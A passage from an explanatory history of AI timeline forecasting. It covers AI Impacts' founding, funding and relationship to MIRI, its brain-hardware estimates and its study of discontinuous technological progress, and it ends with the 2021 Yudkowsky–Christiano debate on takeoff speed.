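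A survey from 1973 suggests that the early record is biased too. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Almost all expected it to take more than 20 years, and their answers were divided roughly between 20 years, 50 years and longer. The best-known public forecasts of the time were more optimistic. Muehlhauser read many of those forecasts in context for a review he finished at Open Philanthropy in 2016, and found that people commonly exaggerate how much hype there was.

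### "When Will AI Be Created?"

Muehlhauser had first reviewed this evidence in May 2013, before Grace found the mistake. His post for MIRI, "When Will AI Be Created?", begins with a disagreement between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI within one to ten decades, while Aaronson thought a few thousand years was more reasonable. If Aaronson was right, people could safely leave the problem to later generations.

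Muehlhauser gave little weight to most surveys of experts because AI enthusiasts were overrepresented in their samples. He suspected the same of the predictions Wang and Potter collected. Michie's sample was more representative. Its most common answer, "more than 50 years", was correct if AI had not arrived by 2023, and few people would say it had. But that answer covers both Yudkowsky's longer estimates and Aaronson's, so even if correct, it did little to settle their disagreement.

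Extending past trends sometimes works better than asking experts. In 1989, 43 participants in the World Computer Chess Championship guessed when a program would beat the human world champion. One chose the correct year, 1997, while 13 chose an earlier year, 28 chose a later one and one said never. Kurzweil, who extended the trend, was almost exactly right. Chess had a rating system, and everyone knew what rating a program needed. Muehlhauser knew of no similar measure for general AI that improved steadily and had a clear threshold for human-level AI.

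Muehlhauser also doubted that anyone could predict when researchers would have the necessary ideas. In the early 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that they would probably all live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that a certain number was transcendental. Mathematicians proved that the number was transcendental within a few years and proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, but the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when Muehlhauser wrote. Wars, economic collapse, a slowdown in chip development or a sudden race between governments could also upset any forecast.

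Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should be confident, by which he meant 70 per cent sure, that AI would come within 30 years or that it would take more than 100. He thought this narrowed the possibilities quite a lot, but it is consistent with thinking AI 60 per cent likely to arrive before 2043, or 60 per cent likely to arrive after 2113. It mainly rules out high confidence, such as being about 90 per cent sure of Aaronson's estimate of a few thousand years.

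In his 2016 review, Muehlhauser gave his own 70 per cent range as 10 to 120 years and called it unstable. He had sometimes persuaded other forecasters to change part of their reasoning, such as how they interpreted past failures, but this rarely changed their dates. He suspected that the reasons people gave, perhaps including his own, were not what produced their forecasts.

### Forecasting from almost no information

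*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) examines how much anyone could say without relying on expert judgement or a theory of intelligence. Fallenstein and Mennen tried to predict when researchers would have a clear idea of how much work remained, rather than when AGI itself would arrive. They compared this point to an aircraft starting to taxi to the runway before take-off.

They argued that the waiting time follows a Pareto distribution, in which short waits are the most likely but very long ones remain possible. One of their justifications extends Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. Suppose that the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, but nobody knows what it is. If every possible rate is equally plausible at the start, and T years have passed without success, then

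probability of no success in the next t years = T / (T + t).

Other starting assumptions can raise this fraction to a power, which makes long waits more or less likely.

AI became a research field at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, 57 years before the paper. The simple formula then gives a 50 per cent chance that taxiing starts within the next 57 years and a 15 per cent chance that it starts within ten (10/67). A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years gives only about 1 per cent for the first ten years. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) reported that the Pareto distribution therefore favours putting much more effort into plans that would produce results soon.

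The result depends heavily on when the count begins. If serious work on general AI started only in 2000, the chance of success in the ten years after 2013 rises to 43 per cent. The formula also gives equal weight to a year in which a handful of people work on AI and a year in which thousands do.

Tom Davidson dealt with both difficulties in a later report for Open Philanthropy. He counted researchers and computing power as well as years. He also used comparable past cases to decide how likely early success had been, because Laplace's rule in its usual form gives a 50 per cent chance of success at the first attempt, which is absurd for AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* gives his central estimate as an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. Davidson deliberately ignored what existing AI systems could do, so his estimate is a starting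 point for people who have that evidence.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

The predictions only partly support the common joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. About a third of the original 95 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. When Armstrong recounted the corrected data for Grace, using a wider band of 10 to 25 years, the share was still only 36 per cent. It was 54 per cent among AGI researchers (seven of 13) but 27 per cent among other AI researchers, nearly as many of whom expected to wait more than 75 years. Armstrong still saw a clear preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the one labelled "other", though he called the data "incredibly sparse".

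The word "always" is harder to test. Forecasters before and after 2000 expected similar waits, but most of these predictions were made within 20 years of each other, so the similarity is weak evidence. The six made before 1980 were unusually optimistic. All gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only about 1.6 per cent of the time (1/2⁶).

Muehlhauser thought a weaker version of the joke might be true. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may guess 10 to 50 years, because less than 10 seems too soon and more than 50 seems overconfident. From a chart of forecasts, he judged by eye that the median date had moved about a year later for every year that passed. But the forecasts were a poor sample of what people in general thought, because about 70 per cent came from the first AI scientists, people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011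 and 2012, or a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s.

Moving the date back is not necessarily a mistake, either. In the simple version of Fallenstein and Mennen's model, the median date in 2013 is 2070. After a year without success, T increases from 57 to 58 and the median date becomes 2072. A forecaster who knows only how long people have been trying should therefore move the date back two years for every year without success.

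More recently, the expected date has moved closer. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* lists the years by which researchers surveyed by AI Impacts thought machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. The year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 24.

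## Setting up a separate forecasting project: AI Impacts from 2014

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014. The project grew out of an experiment in deciding which charitable causes deserve the most attention, and became a website about the future of AI. It published its corrected list of old predictions in 2015.

### From ranking causes to studying AI

According to AI Impacts' careers page, the original experiment compared causes through "structured arguments and iterative discussion". A structured argument breaks a conclusion into the claims it depends on, so that critics can dispute each one and the author can fix the argument in the next round.

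AI Impacts later called this format fragile, and a hypothetical example suggests why. Suppose the argument for funding AI safety depends on five independent claims, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 33 per cent (0.8⁵). A reader who gives one claim only a 20 per cent chance, and the others 80 per cent, gets 8 per cent for the whole argument and has little reason to look at the other four, however good the evidence for them.

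Grace and Christiano turned to AI risk when they noticed how little anyone had researched or written down about it. Their own decisions and many other people's depended on the subject, and they saw plenty of useful projects that nobody was doing. In 2013, Wei Dai had complained to MIRI about much the same gap. Grace and Christiano also replaced the structured arguments with what they called a "knowledge web", a set of linked pages where someone who rejects one page can still use the rest.

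Grace had studied human ecology and science communication, according to her website, *Katja Grace*. She was a visiting fellow at MIRI when she wrote her 2013 report on algorithms, which collected evidence from other fields. AI Impacts applied the same approach to many more questions about AI. Two years after founding the project, she still had a position at MIRI, as a research associate, according to *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar, 2016), a profile for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that funds work on the risks of powerful technologies. TIME magazine later named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI.

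### One question to a page

Grace (2015) explained the project's purpose in *The AI Impacts Blog* on 9 January 2015. Like MIRI, she and Christiano, then its only authors, thought that people's preparations should depend on when and how human-level AI arrives. Software copies of human brains, for example, call for different preparations from AI designed from scratch. They also thought that existing data could improve guesses about these details. They wanted to form reasonable views on when AI will surpass people, which kind will do so first, how fast AI will then develop and how much warning there will be.

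Nobody can look up the answers to questions of that size, so Grace and Christiano divided them into smaller ones. Grace gave this chain as an example:

1. Will AI pass the human level in a sudden jump or gradually?
2. Does AI software often improve in jumps?
3. When does technology in general improve in jumps?
4. Why did explosives improve in a jump when nuclear weapons appeared?

One person can research the last question in a few weeks. The answer, along with answers about other technologies, then becomes evidence for answering the question above it.

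Grace addressed the explosives question in a post that AI Impacts published on 27 February 2015. She guessed that the cause was the move to nuclear reactions, since all earlier explosives had relied on chemical ones. Nuclear reactions release energy from inside the atom's nucleus, where the forces are far stronger, so a kilogram of material can yield millions of times as much energy, far more than chemists could have reached by refining existing explosives.

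She also measured the jump. Engineers rate explosives by relative effectiveness, which compares an explosive with the same weight of TNT. In a passage that Kumar quotes, Grace calculates that relative effectiveness doubled less than twice in the 1,100 years before nuclear weapons, and then more than eleven times when the first ones appeared. Two doublings in 1,100 years is one every 550 years. At that rate, eleven more would take

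11 × 550 = 6,050 years,

which Grace rounded to 6,000 years of progress in one step.

She called this estimate conservative because it treats earlier progress as exponential. The jump would look much bigger if explosives were assumed to have gained the same amount of power every century. Two doublings in 1,100 years multiply the original power by 4, a gain of 3 times the original power. Eleven more doublings bring it to 8,192 times the original, which would take about three million years at that rate. Comparisons between jumps therefore have to use the same assumption for each.

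By September 2016, nuclear weapons were the only technology Grace had found that made substantially more than a hundred years' progress at once. Most of the technologies she had studied showed no jump, or one of 10 to 30 years. Her answer to the third question in the chain was therefore that big jumps are rare and people should not expect one by default. This also gave her a starting point for the first question, though evidence about AI itself could overturn it.

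The cause of the jump matters as well as its size. If explosives jumped because physicists had found a new source of energy, a forecaster can ask whether AI researchers are likely to find something equally new. The project also asked how much warning to expect. Physicists began to consider nuclear energy in 1939 and the United States tested a weapon in 1945, so even a jump of 6,000 years gave people who followed the physics about six years' notice.

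### What pages do better than papers, and what they do worse

The main advantage of a web page over a printed paper is that its author can correct it. Mistakes in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts, for example, went uncorrected for four years. AI Impacts wanted its authors to keep revising their pages as people raised objections, and to describe any remaining disagreements on each page. This suits forecasting, because new evidence keeps arriving and a careful estimate can be out of date within a year.

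Pages are also easier to reuse. In April 2015 Grace posted preliminary prices for computer hardware comparable to a human brain, and in May she posted a new way of estimating how powerful such hardware has to be. Someone estimating when this hardware will become affordable needs both, and can replace either estimate without redoing the other. In its application to FLI, AI Impacts promised to put its articles in the public domain so that other people could use them for their own purposes.

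This only works if someone keeps the pages consistent. When a new estimate of the brain's computing power comes in, someone has to find and update every page that relied on the old one. A paper doesn't need updating after publication, since readers expect it to describe what its authors knew at the time. A web of pages takes more work to maintain as it grows, and funders tend to prefer new research to maintenance.

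AI Impacts did not keep even its short administrative pages up to date. In 2026, it said on its careers page that it was not hiring and, a few lines later, that it was accepting applications. On its donations page, it was still asking for money to complete its 2023 budget. These mistakes don't harm the research, but the same few people maintain the research pages, where outdated numbers are harder to spot. AI Impacts moved much of its work to a wiki, which helps a little because it shows when each page was last edited.

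AI Impacts also published its pages without peer review. Journal referees may miss mistakes, but they are outsiders who have to read the whole argument, and an author can't simply ignore them. AI Impacts had to find its own critics. Grace wrote to Steve Potter, a neuroscientist in Atlanta, after coming across an old article of his about what AI researchers could learn from neuroscience. In July 2015 she invited Robin Hanson to an informal workshop on answering questions about the future, with an emphasis on economics. Such conversations can be more useful than a referee's report, but the author chooses whom to ask and what to do with their answers.

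The project did publish its best-known work in a journal. Its 2016 survey of AI researchers, which it conducted with researchers at Yale and Oxford, became a paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and AI Impacts counts it as the 16th most discussed journal article of 2017. A page on a small project's website would have been unlikely to get as much attention from academics and journalists, though much of the interest was surely in the subject, and wide discussion doesn't prove quality.

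### How far AI Impacts belonged to MIRI

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote on its wiki that it "lives at" MIRI. The two were closely tied legally and in their accounting, but much more loosely in fundraising and in what AI Impacts published.

MIRI has acted as AI Impacts' fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives money and employs staff for a project with no legal body of its own. This saves a small project from registering as a charity, filing tax returns and hiring an accountant. The earliest clear evidence is from June 2018, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to AI Impacts "via the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". It used the same wording for a November 2020 grant, according to *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* from Good Ventures, the foundation that has paid for many of Open Philanthropy's grants. MIRI also received an $82,000 grant for AI Impacts in 2021,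 according to *General Support of AI Impacts*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's database of grants.

AI Impacts raised its own funds, and it does not name MIRI among its past or present funders. Donations through its website legally went to MIRI, which earmarked them for AI Impacts, and donors who sent cheques had to write "For AI Impacts" on them. MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025) include a separate balance that donors had restricted to AI Impacts and that MIRI could not use for its own research. This balance was $416,870 at the end of 2023 and $166,395 at the end of 2024.

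The same accounts allow an estimate of how much AI Impacts spent. MIRI received $310,550 in new restricted money in 2024. Of this, $310,000 came from grants, which is exactly half of a two-year grant of $620,000 that Open Philanthropy had made to AI Impacts, so it was probably the second instalment. If all the new restricted money was for AI Impacts, the project spent

416,870 + 310,550 − 166,395 = $561,025

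in 2024, or about 9 per cent of MIRI's total expenses of $6.5 million.

MIRI seems to have paid for most of this work directly. In 2024 it gave only $119,058 in grants to other people and organisations. Even if all of that had gone to AI Impacts' work, it would be about a fifth of the $561,025 spent. MIRI must have spent the rest itself, on salaries, contractors and running costs, though its accounts do not separate the wages of AI Impacts staff from those of other employees. MIRI also listed Grace as a research associate in 2016, but this is weaker evidence because it gave that title to some people it did not employ.

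AI Impacts described itself in 2023 as "primarily located in Berkeley", which suggests that some of its staff worked elsewhere. MIRI used a Berkeley office rent-free that year, a benefit worth $224,584, and paid for a lease in 2024. The two groups may well have shared office space, since AI Impacts also calls itself "based at" MIRI, but that phrase could equally refer to the legal arrangement.

AI Impacts was editorially independent of MIRI in practice, though this was not guaranteed. Grace and Christiano wrote the first pages, and Grace has led the project since. Open Philanthropy had AI Impacts check its descriptions of the 2018 and 2020 grants before publishing them, so the funder was evidently dealing with the project and not just with its sponsor. The best evidence of independence is that AI Impacts corrected MIRI's own dataset of predictions, and that Grace's advice not to expect big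 jumps by default is hard to reconcile with the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky thought likely. MIRI still went on sponsoring the project. However, a sponsor is legally responsible for how a project spends its money, so MIRI could in principle have refused to pay for something.

### Grants from 2015 to 2023

AI Impacts opened a donations page in May 2015 and received its first two grants by July. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) calculated that the grants would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website. The larger grant came from a contest in which FLI distributed about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy.

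Open Philanthropy became the largest funder and has listed six grants, including one for general support (Open Philanthropy, *AI Impacts — General Support*) and one for surveying researchers (Good Ventures, *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). FLI gave again in 2023 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Impacts*, 2023). The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supported the project in several rounds. For SFF's earlier grants and one from EA Funds, which pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, the table uses totals from the EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*.

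| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | FHI | $8,700 | Work until September 2015 | Grace |
| July 2015 | FLI | $49,310 | The following year's work | Grace |
| December 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $32,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | General support for two years | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 to 2021 rounds | SFF | Over $450,000 | Not stated | EA Forum |
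| September 2020 round | EA Funds | $75,000 | Not stated | EA Forum |
| November 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $50,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $364,893 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $345,000 | Expert survey | Good Ventures |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $620,000 | General support for two years | Open Philanthropy |
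| Second 2023 round | SFF (Tallinn) | $179,000 | General support | Longterm Wiki |
| December 2023 | FLI | $162,000 | General support | Future of Life Institute |

These grants add up to about $2.4 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave $1.5 million. More than two-thirds of the total came in 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts was a very small project in its first few years, with $190,010 in listed grants from 2015 to 2018, or less than $50,000 a year.

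Some of the grants are easy to count twice. The database lists the last two grants in the table as a single award of $341,000, which already includes FLI's $162,000. The $82,000 that MIRI received for AI Impacts in 2021 is probably part of the $450,000 SFF total, since it came from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, through one of the rounds behind that total. The forum entry's figure for Open Philanthropy's support up to July 2022, "over $180,000", is too low. It matches the first three grants but leaves out the $364,893 that Open Philanthropy awarded in June of that year.

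The table omits one grant, $250,000 from the Future Fund, because AI Impacts may never have received the money or may have returned it. The Future Fund was a charitable fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. An older version of the entry on the EA Forum includes the grant, but the later version leaves it out.

### Staff and sponsorship by 2026

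The new money paid for a larger staff. In October 2023 AI Impacts listed four full-time employees: Rick Korzekwa, Zach Stein-Perlman, Harlan Stewart and Jeffrey Heninger. Grace was not on that list, but AI Impacts still named her as its lead researcher in 2024. So about five people were working on the project. This is the highest count with a known date, but the staff may have been larger at other times, especially in summers when the project took on interns.

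At the end of 2024, MIRI held $166,395 for AI Impacts, which would have lasted less than four months at that year's estimated rate of spending. That rate may have been unusually high, because large surveys are expensive and do not happen every year. The project would still have needed new grants or a smaller staff in 2025, and Open Philanthropy lists no grants to it after the ones in 2023.

AI Impacts was still active in 2026, though probably smaller. Its home page listed Grace as its leader and presented results from its 2024 survey, along with blog posts and longer research reports. Grace had also published answers to common questions about the survey's methods in November 2025. The project was not hiring. Its careers page listed three regular staff, but that figure was undated and other text on the page was years old, so it is unknown how many people worked with Grace.

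Whether MIRI still sponsors AI Impacts is also uncertain. The last firm evidence that it does is the balance it held for AI Impacts on 31 December 2024. MIRI reported no change in its accounts, which consider later events up to 4 June 2025, but it might not have thought the end of such a small sponsorship worth reporting. In mid-2026 AI Impacts was still sending donors to MIRI and describing itself as based there, though it had written that wording years earlier. The sponsorship probably continues, since AI Impacts would have a strong reason to correct the name on its cheques if it had moved to another charity. MIRI's accounts for 2025 should show whether it still held money for AI Impacts at the end of that year.

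## Forecasting from brain hardware and from past jumps in technology

Two of AI Impacts' earliest projects looked for evidence about the future of AI without using expert opinion. In one, its researchers estimated when computers as powerful as a human brain would become affordable, which might help predict when human-level AI would arrive. In the other, they counted how often technologies had improved in sudden jumps, to help judge whether AI might do so.

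### Measuring a brain by its messages

Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom had compared brains with computers by estimating how many operations a brain performs per second. But nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations, so it is unclear what to count as an operation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) counted messages instead.

TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. A graph is a set of points joined by links called edges. The Graph 500 ranks supercomputers by how quickly they can follow all the edges in a huge random graph, which tests how fast they move information rather than how fast they do arithmetic. A brain is also a network, in which neurons send electrical pulses, or spikes, to each other across junctions called synapses. AI Impacts treated one spike crossing one synapse as one traversed edge.

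AI Impacts had some reason to think that communication limits what a brain can do. As a computer grows, the connections it needs multiply faster than its processors. The brain also seems to use at least 10 per cent of its energy to send signals, and evolution would probably have reduced that share if the signals mattered little.

The estimate itself is one multiplication:

TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second.

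AI Impacts estimated that the brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses and performs at 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. This implies that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and twice a second (180 × 0.1 = 18, and 320 × 2 = 640). Most of the uncertainty comes from the firing rate, because its estimates span a 20-fold range, while those for the number of synapses span less than a twofold range. Sequoia in California, the fastest machine in the November 2014 ranking, reached nearly 24 trillion TEPS, which is above the lowest estimate for the brain and about a thirtieth of the highest.

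A billion TEPS then cost about $0.26 an hour. A brain's worth cost 18,000 × $0.26, or about $4,700 an hour, on the low estimate, and 640,000 × $0.26, or about $170,000, on the high one. To compete with a person who earns $100 an hour, the price had to fall 47-fold or 1,700-fold. AI Impacts guessed that the TEPS a dollar could buy grew tenfold every four years, so the wait would be

4 × log₁₀(47) = 6.7 years, or 4 × log₁₀(1,700) = 12.9 years.

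That means roughly 2022 to 2028, though AI Impacts gave the upper end as fourteen years in its summary and thirteen in its calculation. The dates depend heavily on the guess about growth. If a tenfold improvement takes eight years instead of four, the range becomes 2028 to 2041.

Only the first of these dates has passed. For the forecast to have come true on the low estimate, a billion TEPS would have to cost about half a cent an hour. When AI Impacts last edited the page, in December 2020, it kept the 2014 ranking and the old prices, so the page doesn't show whether the price was falling on schedule.

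Even a correct forecast of the price would not give the date of human-level AI. Organisations were already paying $2,000 to $40,000 an hour for supercomputers in 2015, so by the low estimate some could afford hardware that matched the brain's communication, but nobody knew what program to run on it. The price matters more once somebody has the program, because it determines how soon the AI would be cheaper than a human worker.

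The comparison also assumes that a spike carries about as much information as a traversed edge, and it ignores communication inside neurons. AI Impacts regarded the result as a minimum for simulating a brain down to its connections and firing. An AI that works differently from a brain might need much less.

### Yudkowsky's objection to biological timelines

In 2020, Cotra forecast AI timelines for Open Philanthropy by asking how much computation it would take to train, as well as run, a program with the required abilities. She used several biological quantities as guides, including the computation a brain performs while growing up and that performed over the whole of evolution. She then estimated when falling prices, better algorithms and higher spending would make such training affordable. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her results as a 10 per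 cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

Yudkowsky attacked this whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written as a series of imaginary conversations. It opens in 1988 with Moravec predicting human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky accepted that people could foresee AGI arriving eventually, since human brains prove that general intelligence is possible and researchers keep making progress, but he did not think they could foresee when. People had also predicted aircraft and nuclear weapons without getting the dates right.

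Yudkowsky's main objection was that the amount of computation a brain uses is a poor guide to how much an AI will need, because engineers will build it by different methods. A goose and an aeroplane both fly, but nobody could have predicted the date of the first aeroplane from how much energy a goose uses. He thought the computation an AI needs depends on ideas that researchers have not had yet, and that nobody could estimate it until they were nearly able to build one. He added that Cotra's proposal would use ten trillion times as much computation as the single brain on which earlier forecasters had based their dates. Biological estimates that can differ by that much do not narrow the answer down very far.

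He also expected such estimates to keep putting AGI reassuringly far away. Alexander paraphrases him as saying that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another estimate that puts AGI 30 years away.

Holden Karnofsky, by then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the report's purpose. Karnofsky read it as giving a rough latest date for transformative AI, so it did not have to identify how people would build it. He argued that if known methods would work with enough computation, and that computation would be affordable by about the middle of the century, a better method could only bring the date forward.

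Yudkowsky had included a version of this defence in his essay and pointed out that if better methods can only bring the date forward, a forecast centred on 2050 is too late. One commenter who defended the biological method agreed, and thought its longer estimates should be treated as upper limits.

Yudkowsky claimed that the method reveals very little about when AGI will arrive and that Cotra's dates were too late. Later events have supported the second claim. In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. Most people in the debate now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, apart from those who think current methods will fail. Alexander also credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom and AI's continued improvement as developers used more computation.

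Part of the error probably came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She estimated that the computation needed would halve every two and a half years, which is a 16-fold cut in a decade. The later estimate for language models was a threefold cut each year, or about 59,000-fold in a decade. The general approach therefore held up better than one of the numbers she put into it. Yudkowsky could reply that this number was a guess about future ideas, and that he had said nobody could make such a guess.

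### Converting a jump into years

In February 2015, AI Impacts began the second project, its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which Grace and her colleagues expanded until 2020. They looked for technologies that had suddenly improved much faster than before.

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions for past jumps in technology to study (AI Impacts, 2019). Some came from questions it posted on Facebook and Quora, and others from searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. It also offered rewards of $50 to $500 for good examples, according to Discover. It studied 38 trends in 21 areas, such as bridge spans and explosives, and left about fifty suggestions unfinished or untouched.

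For each trend, they calculated the average rate of progress up to the latest record. The size of a jump is then

(new record − old record) / past rate − years since the old record.

If a trend has been rising by 1 unit a year and gains 120 units at once, the jump counts as 120 years of progress. If the same gain comes five years after the last record, the jump is 115 years, because five years of progress were expected anyway. For a trend that grows exponentially, the researchers count doublings instead of units.

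Superconductors provide a real case. These materials conduct electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and physicists want that temperature to be as high as possible. The first superconductor, mercury, worked at up to 4.2 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911. By 1986 the record was about 35 kelvins, so it had risen by an average of

(35 − 4.2) / 75 = 0.41 kelvins a year.

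In 1987 physicists found that a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen was a superconductor at about 93 kelvins, 58 kelvins above the previous record. That gain equaled about 141 years of earlier progress but took only one year, so it was about 140 years ahead of the earlier trend.

The result depends partly on the order of discovery. The material that reached 35 kelvins was new in 1986, and the record had been about 23 kelvins since 1973. If physicists had found the yttrium compound first, it would have counted as a jump of more than 200 years, because the average rate would have been lower and the gain larger.

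The discovery also raised the rate of progress from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvins a year. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She had not checked the pattern carefully, but if it is real, a jump is a warning that more fast progress may follow.

### How many jumps AI Impacts found

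AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were of at least a hundred. Many were unremarkable, because the earlier data were so sparse or irregular that almost any new record would have fallen off the expected line. The researchers therefore called a jump "robust" only if they judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. Fourteen robust jumps were of at least a hundred years, and they occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent.

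Ten events caused them, since one event can affect several trends:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, about 2650 BC
- the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858
- the second one, in 1866
- the Paris Gun, a German gun of the First World War that fired shells 25 miles into the air
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
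- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile, in 1957
- the yttrium superconductor.

Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. When Discover reported on the rewards, the project had listed only two jumps. She had inferred that few existed because good examples were hard to find, but when the researchers systematically measured whole trends, they found jumps where they had not been looking for any.

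A forecaster's estimate of the chance of a jump in AI depends on which of the project's figures they use. The 32 per cent covers each trend's whole recorded history, which in some cases is thousands of years long. On average, a trend had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a large, robust jump, which would give AI about a 2 per cent chance over the next 20 years. This is probably too low for a field in which so much happens each year. Large, robust jumps made up 1.4 per cent of new records, so a trend with fifty new records in 20 years would have about an even chance of at least one such jump (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ = 0.51).

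### Chosen cases and chosen measures

AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so its figures overstate how often technologies in general jump. The researchers acknowledged this and called their results a loose upper bound. They also studied some trends over short periods and may have missed earlier jumps, which creates a smaller bias in the other direction.

Missing records can also make gradual progress look like a jump. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing the seeds from cotton, seems to have been a jump of 10 to 25 years. Two obscure machines from 1747 and 1788 look like jumps of over a thousand years each, perhaps only because nobody recorded the gradual improvements before them.

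The choice of measure matters even more, because someone free to choose any measure can often find one that jumps and another that does not. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent study by Nuño Sempere, notes that AI Impacts, in its list of research projects, asked for technologies that had caused a jump "on any metric".

| Event | Measure with a large jump | Measure with a smaller jump or none |
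|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per kilogram: about 7,000 years | Explosive power per dollar: no clear jump |
| First Atlantic telegraph | Speed of a 140-character message: 2,085 years | Speed of a message of over 1,400 words: probably no progress |
| Eiffel Tower | Tallest structure ever built: about 10,000 years | Tallest structure standing at the time: 54 years |

The telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a 1,400-word letter would have taken more than nine days, enough time for a fast ship to carry it across the ocean.

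The Eiffel Tower produced a larger figure than nuclear weapons but is not among the ten events. People had built nothing taller than the Egyptian pyramids for almost four thousand years, so the average rate of progress was tiny and any large gain counted as thousands of years of progress at that rate. The researchers removed some absurd results of this kind by judging which jumps were robust, so the final count depends on their opinion.

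The choice of curve can matter as much. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size normally grows exponentially. But warship size at the time was growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinity within about a decade. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

Measures that people cared less about jumped more often. AI Impacts used the word "feature" for a quality that is desirable but not the main purpose of a product, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends in features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This makes a jump in the overall usefulness of AI seem less likely than a jump in its score on a narrow test.

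Another problem is that a year of progress means very different things in different fields. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. But at 50 points a year, a ten-year jump is 500 points, so a program could have easily beaten all its rivals without counting as a jump. The image recognition program that won the 2012 contest for Hinton's team would not have counted as a ten-year jump either, since it was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. In a field that moves as fast as AI, a lead of two or three years at the old rate might be enough for a sudden takeoff.

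Some of the ten jumps came from smooth progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liner of 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic. But aircraft could not fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as liners. Someone could have seen the jump coming by following the speed and range of aircraft, but not by following only the record for crossing the Atlantic.

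### The conversations of 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this kind of evidence in September 2021, in an online chat that MIRI published late that year. They began with Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds, and others joined over the following days, including Cotra, Shulman, Rohin Shah and Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Grace did not take part, but the participants used her investigation.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because slightly worse AI would come before the full version. He forecast that world output would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Doubling now takes about 25 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* refers readers to Grace for examples of similarly smooth progress in other technologies. She had found many, but also ten large jumps, which readers tended to forget. One reader admitted remembering her post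 for two years as showing that jumps hardly ever happen.

Yudkowsky agreed that every invention has forerunners, but argued that a forerunner with 95 per cent of the technology may have less than 10 per cent of the effect. Fermi's reactor was almost the same machine an hour before its chain reaction started, but it produced hardly any power then. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they have come nowhere near reaching the Moon. He thought the chimpanzee case outweighed the record of ordinary technologies because it shows that a small change in the design of a mind can bring a huge range of new abilities.

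Christiano had answered in his essay that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas companies will try to make every AI system as useful as they can. He argued that if general intelligence is valuable, they will build weak forms of it as soon as possible. Yudkowsky replied that this difference might change the path of progress but was not a reason to expect smooth progress.

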